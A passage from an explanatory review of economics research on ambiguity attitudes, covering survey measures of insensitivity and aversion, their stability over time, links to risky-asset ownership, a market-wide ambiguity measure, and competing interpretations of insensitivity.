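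Education and financial knowledge were related to a but not to b. With other characteristics held constant, a was 0.034 lower for each additional step on a six-step education scale and 0.022 lower for each additional correct answer on a 12-question financial literacy test. People without investments had a higher average a than investors, but about the same average b.

Age, sex, education, income and similar characteristics explained about 6% of the variation in b. This is the fairest figure to compare with the large urn surveys, where personal characteristics explained at most 3%. Adding financial literacy and attitudes to known risks raised the figure to 23%, and Anantanasuwong and colleagues see the gap between 23% and 3% as a sign that bets on real assets produce more reliable answers. Of the added characteristics, only risk aversion had a strong link with b. The researchers measured risk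 aversion with choice lists in the same sitting, so a habit of answering choice lists in a certain way could have contributed to that link. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found no correlation between ambiguity aversion and risk aversion after controlling for other characteristics.

### Six rounds of the same bets

The second survey covered people who make the financial decisions in their households, whether or not they invested. Half of the respondents were women, the average age was 57, and 20% of those whose savings data were available owned risky assets such as shares, funds or bonds. The figures below come from the choice model with a random error term, and the values of b are twice the published ones.

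| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | −0.44 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| a | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

These percentiles come from single waves, so some of the spread is measurement error. When von Gaudecker and colleagues combined each person's waves, b ranged from −0.26 to 0.44 and a from 0.15 to 0.85 for the middle 90% of people.

Even a median b as small as 0.06 can noticeably affect choices. Suppose someone has the median values of a, b and the error term. If she thinks an event has a 50% chance and the wheel also offers 50%, she bets on the event only 36% of the time. She bets on it 95% of the time when both chances are 25%, and 1% of the time when both are 75%. Her insensitivity therefore affects her choices much more than her aversion does when the chances are further from 50%.

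The averages of a and b changed little over the two and a half years. Between the first and last waves, b fell by about 0.05 and a did not change significantly. In May 2020, soon after the pandemic had caused large swings in share prices, both were a little above their trends. People's errors were also larger in that wave.

Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. The correlation between people's estimates from the first three waves and the last three was 0.25 for b and 0.36 for a. Large studies of risk aversion have found similar correlations, between 0.13 and 0.48. A low correlation could mean that attitudes change or that each wave measures stable attitudes imprecisely. With six waves, researchers can distinguish between these explanations.

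Suppose each wave's estimate x is the sum of a lasting attitude T and a temporary error that is independent from wave to wave. The covariance between any two waves is then Var(T). The slope of a line that predicts a late wave from an early one is Var(T)/Var(x), which is less than 1 even if T never changes. Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore used a second early wave to correct the slope:

corrected slope = Cov(early wave 2, late wave) / Cov(early wave 2, early wave 1).

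If T has stayed the same, both covariances equal Var(T) and the corrected slope is 1. If people's attitudes have drifted, their answers in two early waves will resemble each other more than their answers in an early and a late wave, and the slope will typically be below 1.

They used the same kind of correction to compare sources of uncertainty. In November 2019, respondents also bet on the coming winter's temperature, for example that it would be at least 1°C above the average of the previous five winters. They used stock-index estimates from other survey waves to help remove the errors.

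| Prediction | b, plain slope | b, corrected | a, plain slope | a, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index in late waves, from index in early waves | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Temperature, from index in the same wave | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Over time, neither corrected slope differs significantly from 1, so the lasting part of each attitude hardly drifted. Between sources, if one person's lasting b for the index is 0.10 higher than another's, her b for temperature will also be about 0.10 higher on average, but the same difference in a carries over as only 0.06. This is stronger evidence that insensitivity depends partly on the source than the correlations between the four assets are, because the correction removes the errors that make insensitivity look less consistent than it is.

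A single survey remains inaccurate even after the correction. On these figures, only about a quarter of the variation in one wave's b reflects a lasting attitude. If the errors are independent, averaging six waves would raise that share to about two thirds for b, and from 36% to about 77% for a. The correction also counts any lasting habit as an attitude, including Hana's habit of always choosing the wheel.

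Surprisingly, a person's *b* for the index predicted their *b* for temperature in the same sitting (a plain slope of 0.69) far better than it predicted their *b* for the same index at least six months later (0.25). Something temporary, such as the person's mood or how much they liked the wheel, must have affected both sets of answers on the day. For *a*, the two slopes are almost the same.

This weakens the case that bets on real assets measure aversion more reliably than urns do. The investors in the first survey answered about all four assets in one sitting, so some of the high correlation between their values of b may have come from influences that lasted only that day. Over longer periods, b for the Amsterdam index does not look more stable than b for an urn. When London students repeated an urn task after five months, their two results had a correlation of 0.39, although there were only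 26 students.

### Four types of respondent

Averages for each index do not show which combinations of index values are common. To find these, von Gaudecker and colleagues estimated one a, one b and one error size σ for each person across all waves. They then used the k-means algorithm, which sorts people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is as close as possible to their group's average.

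| | Near neutral | Averse | Seeking | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 30% | 27% | 23% | 20% |
| Average b | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Average a | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Average σ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Higher education | 56% | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Women | 40% | 60% | 52% | 47% |
| Average financial assets | €55,000 | €23,000 | €39,000 | €34,000 |

The near-neutral type scored by far the highest on numeracy. Even these people were not fully sensitive to likelihood, since their average a was 0.28.

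Despite its name, the seeking type has an average b only slightly below zero, and its high insensitivity is more striking. A typical member bets on the event rather than the wheel 93% of the time when both have a 25% chance, but only 24% of the time when both have a 75% chance. For the averse type, the figures are 58% and 1%.

The four types are not clearly separate clusters. The estimates for the first three form a continuous cloud, which the algorithm divides, and members of the noisy type are scattered across it. Three groups were best by one statistical criterion and fourteen by another. With three groups, most members of the seeking type join the near-neutral type, and the seeking type disappears. With five or eight, the additional groups lie between the original ones. Four groups are therefore a convenient summary. When the researchers use the plain formulas, 80% of people stay in the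 same type, so the division does not depend much on the choice model.

### Which index predicts what people own?

Anantanasuwong and colleagues examined whether investors were more likely to own an asset if they had a low a or a low b for it. They left out the Amsterdam stock index because none of the 295 investors owned a fund that tracked it. The table shows how many percentage points lower ownership was when a or b was higher by 1 and the other was held constant. Standard errors are in brackets.

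| Also held constant | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Type of asset | 4.3 (1.5) | 3.5 (1.8) |
| Type of asset and personal characteristics | 3.3 (1.5) | 2.0 (1.9) |
| All of these, financial literacy and risk attitudes | 2.9 (1.5) | 2.8 (2.2) |

The link with a is statistically significant at the 5% level in the first two rows, and the link with b is not significant in any row. In the last row, however, the two estimates are almost identical, and only b's larger margin of error sets them apart. Both indices have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and a difference of that size in either is associated with ownership about 1.5 percentage points lower, compared with average ownership of 11% across the three assets.

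To reduce the effect of errors, the researchers also replaced each index with a prediction from their statistical model and left out values of a below 0 or above 1. With every control included, the estimates became 8.8 points for a and 1.8 for b. The gap widened, but the standard error for a also rose, to 5.1 points, so the estimate for a is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The results for separate assets are harder to trust. About 30% of the investors (about 89 people) owned shares in the company they had been asked about, 2.4% (about seven) owned cryptocurrency and 1.4% (about four) owned a fund tracking the MSCI World index. A higher *a* was associated with lower ownership of the fund and of cryptocurrency, but had no significant link with owning shares in the familiar company, the only asset with many owners. The finding that ambiguity-averse investors avoided Bitcoin also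 rests on about seven owners.

Von Gaudecker and colleagues asked more broadly whether people owned any risky assets, using data on the savings of 1,727 people. The next table shows how each type's ownership rate differs from the near-neutral type's, in percentage points. The controls include age, sex, education, income, wealth, risk aversion and numeracy.

| Type | Without controls | With controls |
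|---|---|---|
| Averse | −23 | −8 |
| Seeking | −10 | −2 |
| High noise | −18 | −5 |

With controls, only the difference for the averse type is significant at the 5% level. People of this type also put the smallest share of their savings into risky assets. Administrative wealth records gave similar results for this type, so the link does not depend on how people reported their savings in the survey.

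The averse and seeking types have similar insensitivity (a = 0.71 and 0.64) but differ by 0.41 in aversion (b). After controls, the averse type was about seven percentage points less likely to own risky assets than the seeking type, a significant difference. The seeking and near-neutral types differ mainly in insensitivity, and their ownership rates were almost the same after controls. In this survey, strong insensitivity therefore went with low ownership mainly when people were also averse. The survey cannot show whether aversion would matter without insensitivity, because the choice model does not allow b to exceed a.

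The first survey found a link with *a* and the second with *b*, but the results do not necessarily conflict. The first survey compared the assets held by people who had already decided to invest, so it would not show whether aversion keeps people out of financial markets altogether. Errors may also explain part of the difference. The plain formulas give careless people a high value of *a*, and the noisy type in the second survey owned few risky assets. The link with *a* in the first survey could therefore partly reflect carelessness, or the low numeracy that often accompanies it.

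The comparison between investors and people without investments seems to pose a bigger problem. If aversion keeps people from investing, non-investors should have a higher average b, but the two groups' averages were about the same. The figures for the four types suggest why the researchers may have missed a difference. They imply that about 32% of near-neutral people owned risky assets, compared with 9% of the averse type, 22% of the seeking type and 14% of the noisy type. Among people without risky assets, the averse and seeking types partly cancel out in the average b. With these ownership rates, the average b of non-owners is only about 0.06 higher than that of owners, while their average a is about 0.08 higher.

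With 295 investors and 230 others, the difference in average b has a standard error of about 0.04 if b varies equally within both groups, so a true difference of 0.06 could easily go undetected. The standard error for a is about 0.03, so a difference of 0.08 is much easier to detect.

Neither survey shows that ambiguity attitudes cause people to hold fewer risky assets. Owning shares could cause a low value of a rather than result from it. Urn questions reduce this problem, but bets on a stock index do not. Something else, such as growing up with parents who invested, could also affect both ambiguity attitudes and share ownership. Controls reduced the averse type's gap from 23 points to eight, and unmeasured characteristics might account for some of the rest. But if aversion kept people out of shares and left them poorer, controlling for wealth would hide part of its effect.

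Von Gaudecker and colleagues repeated their questions, but this does not solve the problem, because they gave each person one fixed type and did not test whether a change in attitude came before a change in holdings. Anantanasuwong and colleagues propose an experiment that would provide better evidence. Researchers would give some people financial training, then track their perceived ambiguity and their investments. Anantanasuwong and colleagues tentatively expect such training to increase share ownership more than trying to change people's aversion would. The second survey supports part of this reasoning, since insensitivity depended more on the source than aversion did, but it did not test whether training reduces insensitivity or changes what people own.

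### What market data can measure

Surveys measure how individuals respond to ambiguity. *Asset pricing and ambiguity* (Brenner and Izhakian, 2018) instead uses share prices to measure how much ambiguity there is in the American market as a whole. This measure has a single value each month, but people surveyed about the same Amsterdam index in the same month had widely different values of *a*.

The measure, written ℧² and pronounced "mho squared", is based on how much the probabilities of returns vary. If an asset has several possible returns and p stands for the probability of one of them,

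℧² = the sum of E[p] × Var[p] over all possible returns.

Brenner and Izhakian illustrate this with an asset that will either lose 10% or gain 20%. If each outcome has a known probability of 50%, the average return is 5%, the standard deviation is 15% and ℧ is 0. Now suppose that the chance of a gain is either 40% or 60%, and that both are equally likely. Each outcome still has an average probability of 0.5, but this probability now has a variance of 0.01. Therefore

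℧² = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01,

and ℧ is 0.1. The standard deviation of returns is still 15%, so ambiguity has increased while risk has stayed the same. An investor's dislike of ambiguity does not enter the calculation.

Nobody can observe the probabilities of real returns, so the researchers estimated them from trading data. They used five-minute prices, from February 1993 to December 2016, of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. For each day, they calculated the mean and variance of up to 78 five-minute returns and assumed that a bell curve with these values described that day's possible returns. The 20 to 22 curves for a month served as the market's set of priors. They divided daily returns from −6% to 6% into 60 bands, with a tail on each side, calculated how much the probability of each band and tail varied from day to day, and combined the results.

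Adjusted for the width of the bands, ℧ averaged 0.99 and reached 2.4 during the financial crisis in autumn 2008. It had almost no correlation with the volatility of returns (0.03). From 2004 to 2007, for example, volatility was low but ℧ was fairly high. Brenner and Izhakian suggest that a long rise in prices makes investors unsure how likely a sharp fall is. Consistent with this, ℧ was higher after several months of good returns.

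There are two reasons to doubt that ℧ captures only ambiguity. First, the mean of a day's five-minute returns, scaled up to a full day, is the market's return during that day's trading, which varies even if everyone knows the true distribution, just as a fair coin does not always land the same way. The researchers ran tests to check that chance variation from a single distribution could not have produced their results. Second, the bands have a fixed width. If every return in a month were half as large, each day's probabilities would fall into about half as many bands, and ℧ would roughly double even though the pattern of returns was the same. Some of the high values in calm years may therefore come from the fixed band width rather than from investors' uncertainty about probabilities.

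Brenner and Izhakian also try to infer the market's attitude to ambiguity. In their model, investors require a higher return on shares than on safe government bills, and this extra return has two parts:

extra return = γ × ½ × variance of returns + η × average size of deviations from the expected return × ℧².

Here γ is aversion to risk and η is the attitude to ambiguity, which may change with the chance of a favourable return. The researchers forecast each quantity from earlier months, then estimated the values of γ and η that best fitted the following month's returns. They estimated η separately for ten ranges of the forecast chance of a favourable return. A positive η indicates ambiguity aversion and a negative η indicates ambiguity seeking. The estimates were positive whenever the chance was above 49%, and negative in two of the three ranges below 49%.

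This looks like the survey finding that people avoid ambiguity for likely gains and seek it for unlikely ones. But the forecast chances ran only from about 45% to 57%, so the estimates don't cover very likely or very unlikely gains. Each range contained about 26 months on average, and the model explained less than 10% of the variation in monthly returns. The model also treats the market as one representative investor. The same η could come from investors with similar attitudes or from a mixture of strongly averse and strongly ambiguity-seeking ones, so it cannot replace a survey of individuals.

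The theory behind the measure is disputed. Fu, Melenberg and Schweizer (2023), in *Comment on A theoretical foundation of ambiguity measurement*, argue that a crucial step in its derivation is wrong and that ranking options by ℧² does not represent the intended preferences. Izhakian, in *A Theoretical Foundation of Ambiguity Measurement*, replies that their criticism uses a setting that does not fit his models. For example, he says they replace bets on events with lotteries, which he considers invalid for people whose choices do not follow a single set of probabilities. If Fu and colleagues are right, ℧ can still describe how much the estimated daily distributions vary, but the theory would no longer justify using it to separate the amount of ambiguity from investors' attitudes to ambiguity.

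## Whether insensitivity reflects perceived ambiguity

Even after von Gaudecker and colleagues allowed for answering errors, the median value of a among Dutch respondents was 0.60 for the Amsterdam stock index. Many researchers call a perceived ambiguity because it equals the width of the set of priors in the alpha-maxmin model with ε-contamination. But a person could have a high value of a without considering several probabilities. She might give stock market events similar weights however likely she thinks they are, or she might find the choice hard and give a middling answer.

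### Three readings of one line

Investor Y's answers, m(E) = 0.25 + 0.4 P(E), fit all three descriptions. If the insensitivity index a reflects a set of priors, Y has a wide range of probabilities in mind for each event and is slightly pessimistic.

If *a* reflects weighting, as in source theory, Y has a single probability for each event but a flat weighting function for the stock market. Gutierrez and Kemel (2025) describe people this way in *Measuring natural source dependence*.

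The third description comes from Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*. Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about which decision is best for her. Someone who cannot work out her best answer exactly combines a rough assessment with a default, which is the answer she would give without thinking:

answer = λ × assessment + (1 − λ) × default.

The assessment is right on average, and it gets a smaller weight λ when it is noisier. If an otherwise neutral person's matching probabilities follow this rule, their average for an event E is λP(E) + (1 − λ)d, where d is the default. Index a is then 1 − λ. For Y, λ is 0.4 and d is about 0.42. Enke and Graeber note that their rule has the same form as neo-additive weighting. It also matches the alpha-maxmin line, with ε = 1 − λ and α = 1 − d. We therefore cannot tell from Y's bets which description is right.

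A shortcut towards the middle raises a only if people fall back on a similar chance for every bet, as when they treat "I win or I don't" as 50-50. If they instead fall back on one third for each of the three bands in the six-bet method and two thirds for any two of them, the average answers are still 1/3 and 2/3, so a is 0. For a to rise, respondents must also find the index harder to think about than the wheel, or drift towards the middle when choosing between them. If the shortcut distorted a 30% chance on the index and a 30% chance on the wheel equally, it would cancel out of the matching probability.

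Enke and Graeber tested their account in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one experiment, people stated the sure amount they valued as much as a known chance of winning a prize of between $15 and $25. They then said how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them lay within 50 cents of that amount. The less certain they were, the less their valuations responded to the chance of winning. When people reported complete certainty, the median valuation showed essentially no distortion of probabilities. Writing the chances as algebraic expressions, or adding a second stage to the lottery, made people less certain and their valuations less responsive. These lotteries had known odds, so a set of priors cannot explain the result.

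In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and Graeber found that people with more cognitive uncertainty also gave more compressed answers when the odds were unknown. Henkel objects that both insensitivity and ambiguity aversion contribute to the compression in their design, so it does not isolate index a.

Cognitive uncertainty and perceived ambiguity are different in principle. Enke and Graeber asked people to forecast the American stock market and to say how sure they were that they had made the best guess from the information they had. Someone who knows nothing about shares could be certain that 50% is her best guess and still regard a wide range of chances as possible. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. Enke and Graeber recall that intelligence officers told Barack Obama there was a 30% to 95% chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and that he replied, "This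 is 50:50." They interpret the reply as meaning "I don't know". But someone who fits the alpha-maxmin model, perceives that range and has an α of about 0.69 would also answer 50%.

The readings differ more clearly in what they predict when circumstances change.

| Change | Set of priors | Weighting | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| People get relevant information | a falls | a can fall or stay the same | a falls if the choice gets easier |
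| The choice gets harder, with the same information | a stays the same | a can rise or stay the same | a rises |
| People have less time | a stays the same if they still use what they know | a can rise or stay the same | a rises |
| People state a wider range of probabilities | a is higher | no necessary link | no necessary link |

The weighting account is hard to refute because a source's weighting function can change for many reasons. Its advocates can accept that information changes the function without accepting that people have sets of priors in mind.

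### Stated ranges beside real bets

Henkel tested the first reading by asking people for their ranges. His 126 subjects, nearly all students, took part online at scheduled times. They placed the six bets, for €10, on temperature changes either four days or eight weeks away, with two sets of cut-offs for each horizon.

Subjects also gave their best guess of the probability of each of the three bands, and the guesses had to add up to 100%. They then moved a slider between "absolutely imprecise" and "absolutely precise". Each step away from full precision widened the range around the guess by one percentage point in both directions. Henkel measured perceived ambiguity as the average width of the three ranges. A width of 0 means a single probability for each band, and 1 means any probability is possible.

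His main analysis covers 113 people. He left out those who repeatedly valued single events more than composite ones, and those who always bet on the temperature.

| Horizon and middle band | Range width | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, −1.8°C to 1.8°C | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.13 |
| Four days, −1°C to 1.5°C | 0.27 | 0.51 | −0.13 |
| Eight weeks, −1.8°C to 1.8°C | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| Eight weeks, −1°C to 1.5°C | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.11 |

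With the longer horizon, the ranges were about 67% wider and *a* was 43% or 31% higher, depending on the cut-offs. Average *b* hardly changed.

People with wider ranges tended to have a higher insensitivity index a, with a correlation of 0.50 across all four parts of the experiment, or 0.45 with no participants excluded. When Henkel used the two sets of cut-offs to correct for measurement error, the correlation was 0.63 for the short horizon and 0.51 for the long one. Range width was almost uncorrelated with the aversion index b (−0.02).

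Changes in the two measures were also related. On average, a rose by 0.43 among the quarter of subjects whose ranges widened most and fell by 0.10 among the quarter whose ranges widened least or narrowed. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between people, because a lasting habit, such as always choosing round numbers, would not make the two measures change together.

One objection is that Henkel did not pay subjects for stating their ranges accurately. He replies that there is no true range to check an answer against, and that a payment scheme would require assumptions about the preferences he wanted to study. Subjects had no reason to lie, and he cites studies in which unpaid questions about beliefs worked well under such conditions. He adds that the ranges would not have widened for the longer horizon if subjects had moved the slider carelessly.

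This reply deals better with random answers than with answers that merely sound sensible. People know that weather forecasts are less accurate for later dates, so a subject might choose a less precise setting for the later date without having a set of probabilities in mind. The lack of payment cannot explain the rise in a, however, because subjects placed the bets for real money. Answering both kinds of question probably did not matter either, since their order made no significant difference.

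The correlation of 0.50 may come partly from cognitive uncertainty, because Henkel modelled the slider on one that Enke and Graeber had used to measure it. In their early experiments, Enke and Graeber asked people to complete the statement that they were certain the optimal guess lay between two numbers, and each step of the slider moved both numbers by one percentage point. Henkel's wording differs, but a subject who found the weather question confusing could have answered both versions in the same way.

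The longer horizon may also have changed more than the amount of ambiguity. Four days ahead, a weather forecast can make one of the three bands very unlikely, and the six-bet formula then overstates people's sensitivity. For the CAC 40 bettor, this distortion was about as large as the difference in a between Henkel's horizons. The distortion should be weaker eight weeks ahead, when there is no useful forecast. It could also produce the link between the changes in range width and a, because people who had seen the forecast would have both narrow ranges and uneven beliefs. The subjects' best guesses could help separate the explanations, for example if the comparison were limited to people who gave every band a reasonable chance at both horizons.

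The data also allow a stricter test of the alpha-maxmin model with ε-contamination, which requires the same range width for every event. The model fits fairly well, with a median below 0.1 on Henkel's measure of how much a subject's three widths differ. The slider may have improved the fit, since anyone who left it in a similar position each time would report similar widths.

The model also requires *a* to equal the width, but on average *a* exceeded the stated width by about 0.2, and the two were within 0.1 of each other for only 16% to 27% of subjects. A regression predicted *a* to be 0.32 for someone who reported no range, and 0.07 higher for each extra 0.10 of width. Random errors in the stated widths would flatten this line and raise its starting point, but they would not make the average width smaller than the average *a*. Either subjects understated their ranges, or something besides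 the ranges also made their bets insensitive.

Henkel concludes that models with several priors describe the mechanism behind insensitivity as well as reproducing its results. The evidence supports a link between the insensitivity index a and people's confidence in their probabilities, but it does not show that people calculate with the lowest and highest probabilities in a range.

### Inferring a range from choices

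Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, objects to asking people for a range of probabilities, because models of ambiguity describe behaviour and not thoughts. A range might explain a person's choices even if she could not state it. He proposes inferring the range from her willingness to hedge.

In the simplest version, an investor chooses one of three bets with the same prize. The first gives her a chance q of winning if the stock index rises. The second gives her a chance 1 − q if it doesn't. The third mixes the first two and gives her a chance q(1 − q) whatever the index does. The researcher then repeats the question with different values of q.

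Suppose she follows the maxmin model and thinks the chance of a rise is between 40% and 60%. The table shows her lowest possible chance of winning each bet.

| q | Bet on a rise | Bet on no rise | Mixture | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.21 | Rise |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Mixture |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.21 | No rise |

In the worst case, the bet on a rise wins with a chance of 0.40q. The mixture wins with a chance of q(1 − q), so it is better than that bet when 1 − q is above 0.40. By the same reasoning, it is better than the bet on no rise when 1 − q is below 0.60. She therefore takes the mixture when 1 − q is between 0.40 and 0.60, which is exactly her range. A person with a single probability never strictly prefers the mixture.

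The method assumes that people are ambiguity-averse. Someone who likes ambiguity never takes the mixture, however wide her range of probabilities, so she looks like someone with a single probability. In Henkel's experiment, between 66% and 75% of subjects had a negative b, so the method would probably have found no range for most of them. Schmidt later added a version that can detect ambiguity seeking by having people compare the mixture with each of the other bets separately, but he did not use it in his experiment.

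Even among averse people, the values at which a person mixes match her range exactly only under maxmin. In the smooth model, these values lie inside her range and cover nearly all of it only if she is averse enough or the prize matters enough to her. In the alpha-maxmin model, the bets measure index b, which is 1 − m(E) − m(not E), instead of the range. For example, suppose investors X and Y both give a 50% event and its complement matching probabilities of 0.45. Both would take the mixture when 1 − q is between 0.45 and 0.55, an interval of length b, although Y's set of priors is six times as wide as X's. Schmidt accepts that perception and attitude cannot be separated for such general classes of preferences.

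The later version of Schmidt's paper, published in 2025 as *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets*, reports an experiment in which 88 students in Frankfurt placed bets for a prize of €10. Some bets were on drawing a blue ball from an urn in which 30 of the 90 balls were blue. Others were on drawing a dotted ball, when anywhere from 0 to 60 of the balls could have dots. The students also bet on whether the German stock index would be up about half an hour after trading opened, and on whether another participant had refused to cooperate in a game.

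| Event | Share who took the mixture over a range of odds |
|---|---|
| Blue ball, known odds | 15% |
| Dotted ball, unknown odds | 40% |
| Rise in the stock index | 32% |
| Other participant's choice | 29% |

The difference in hedging between the stock index and the dotted ball was not statistically significant. The share who hedged on the dotted ball fell sharply after students had seen ten draws from the urn. Some hedging must reflect errors or a dislike of complicated bets, because 15% hedged even when the odds were known.

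The effect of the ten draws suggests that information reduces perceived ambiguity if the students' attitudes stayed the same, which Schmidt regards as a typical assumption. Without that assumption, the effect could also reflect weaker aversion. The bets do not measure *a*, so we cannot tell from them whether the students who hedged most were also the least sensitive to likelihood.

### More information and less time

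Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues measured insensitivity directly while people gained information (*Learning under ambiguity*, 2013; published in a journal in 2018). They used shares newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange because new shares have no price history. The 64 subjects, all finance students in Rotterdam, did not know which companies they were betting on and learned about the shares' earlier returns during the experiment.

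The day's price change could fall into one of three bands: up by at least 0.5%, down by at least 0.5%, or in between. Subjects stated the sure amount of money that was as good as a bet on each band, and on "middle or up". Baillon and colleagues measured each person's utility for money separately and used it to convert these amounts into weights, W. The neo-additive model then implies

1 − W(middle or up) − W(down) = b

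W(middle) + W(up) − W(middle or up) = (a − b)/2.

The first equation is the complement test. The second measures how much more the two separate bets are worth than the combined one. Because b is known, this difference gives a.

As subjects received more information, the insensitivity index a fell, while b, which Baillon and colleagues call pessimism, stayed the same. They had expected b to fall too, because several earlier studies had found less pessimism among people who knew more about a source. Subjects still deviated significantly from expected utility after receiving the information.

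These values of a and b come from amounts of money, so they include any distortion in how people treat known chances and are not directly comparable with the survey figures. That distortion cannot easily explain the fall in a, since learning about a share should not change how a person treats a known 30% chance.

We would expect this result if *a* reflects the width of a set of priors, but Baillon and colleagues let the reader choose between this description and weighting. They used the weighting form for individual subjects because several had a negative *a*, which no set of priors can produce. The shortcut account could also fit if a price history made the question feel easier. But a price history also gives people more to process, and if having more to process makes a choice harder, *a* should have risen.

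Henkel summarises an experiment in which Baillon, Huang and colleagues gave some people little time to decide. The hurried participants had a higher a, but not a higher b. Time pressure changes how people process information, but it does not remove anything they know about the stock index. A purely informational account therefore needs the extra assumption that hurried people use less of what they know. The shortcut account predicts the rise in a without that assumption.

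Carelessness could also produce this pattern. If hurried subjects answered an extra tenth of the questions without reading them, an a of 0.20 would rise to 0.28. By Henkel's account, the average b in that study was between −0.06 and −0.11, so this would have moved b by only about 0.01, a change that a study of that kind could easily miss. The experiment is good evidence that a depends on mental effort, but it does not distinguish a deliberate shortcut from carelessness.

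### Does a stable b mean a fixed α?

In both the learning experiment and Henkel's study, a changed while b stayed about the same. Researchers often interpret this as a fixed taste for or against ambiguity combined with changing perception. In the alpha-maxmin model, however, the taste is α, and under ε-contamination

b = (2α − 1)ε.

If α is fixed at any value other than 0.5, b must change in proportion to perceived ambiguity, ε, so a stable b is not evidence that α is fixed.

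Henkel's averages show how much the two ideas differ. Taking a as the measure of ε, the next table gives the value b would have had eight weeks ahead if α had kept its four-day value.

| Middle band | α at four days | Predicted b at eight weeks | Actual b at eight weeks | α at eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8°C to 1.8°C | 0.36 | −0.19 | −0.14 | 0.39 |
| −1°C to 1.5°C | 0.37 | −0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 |

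Contrary to the prediction, subjects did not become more ambiguity-seeking. The gaps between prediction and result are only about twice the likely sampling error, so they are weak evidence against the prediction. If the stated range width measures ε instead, the predicted b is −0.22 in both rows and the gaps are larger.

Each person could have a fixed α that differs from other people's, which averages would not show. When ambiguity increases, b rises for someone with an α of 0.7 and falls for someone with an α of 0.3, so their average stays the same while their values move further apart. If everyone's ε had grown in the same proportion as average a, the standard deviation of b would have risen from 0.23 to 0.33 for the first set of cut-offs and from 0.22 to 0.29 for the second. It was actually 0.23 for the first and 0.26 for the second. Errors in b would make the expected increase smaller,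 so this too is only a rough test.

One result does favour individual values of α. Henkel let the relationship between range width and b differ from person to person, and these differences accounted for 20% of the variation in b. With only four observations per person, chance alone would produce about 11%. So b may have risen with ambiguity for some people and fallen for others. But subjects answered both sets of questions about one horizon before moving on to the other, so a passing mood could have had a similar effect.

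Correlations between assets don't settle the question either. Someone with an α of 0.8 would have a b of 0.30 for an asset with an ε of 0.5, and 0.42 for one with an ε of 0.7. She would look averse to both, but so would someone who subtracts a constant amount from every bet.

The learning experiment creates the same difficulty. Suppose a person's b stays at 0.10 while information lowers her a from 0.60 to 0.30. Her α then rises from 0.58 to 0.67, as if learning about the share had made her more pessimistic about the remaining ambiguity. If her a fell to 0.10, she would need an α of 1, and if it fell further, no α could produce her b. Baillon and colleagues note that α depends on a as well as b, so the two measure pessimism differently. A stable b is more simply explained if b itself is the lasting trait.

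Theorists face a similar problem when people's apparent attitudes to ambiguity change with how well off they are. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) examines whether such changes come from perception, attitude or both. It doesn't assume a fixed attitude. It starts from a version of the smooth model in which both can vary, and identifies when perception alone can explain the changes while attitude stays stable.

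A b that changes with the amount of ambiguity would be better evidence for a fixed α. For most students in Klingebiel and Zhu's study, b did change this way with sampled urns, as the formula predicts for anyone with an α above 0.5. But many also seemed to switch from liking ambiguity to disliking it as it increased, which a fixed α rules out.
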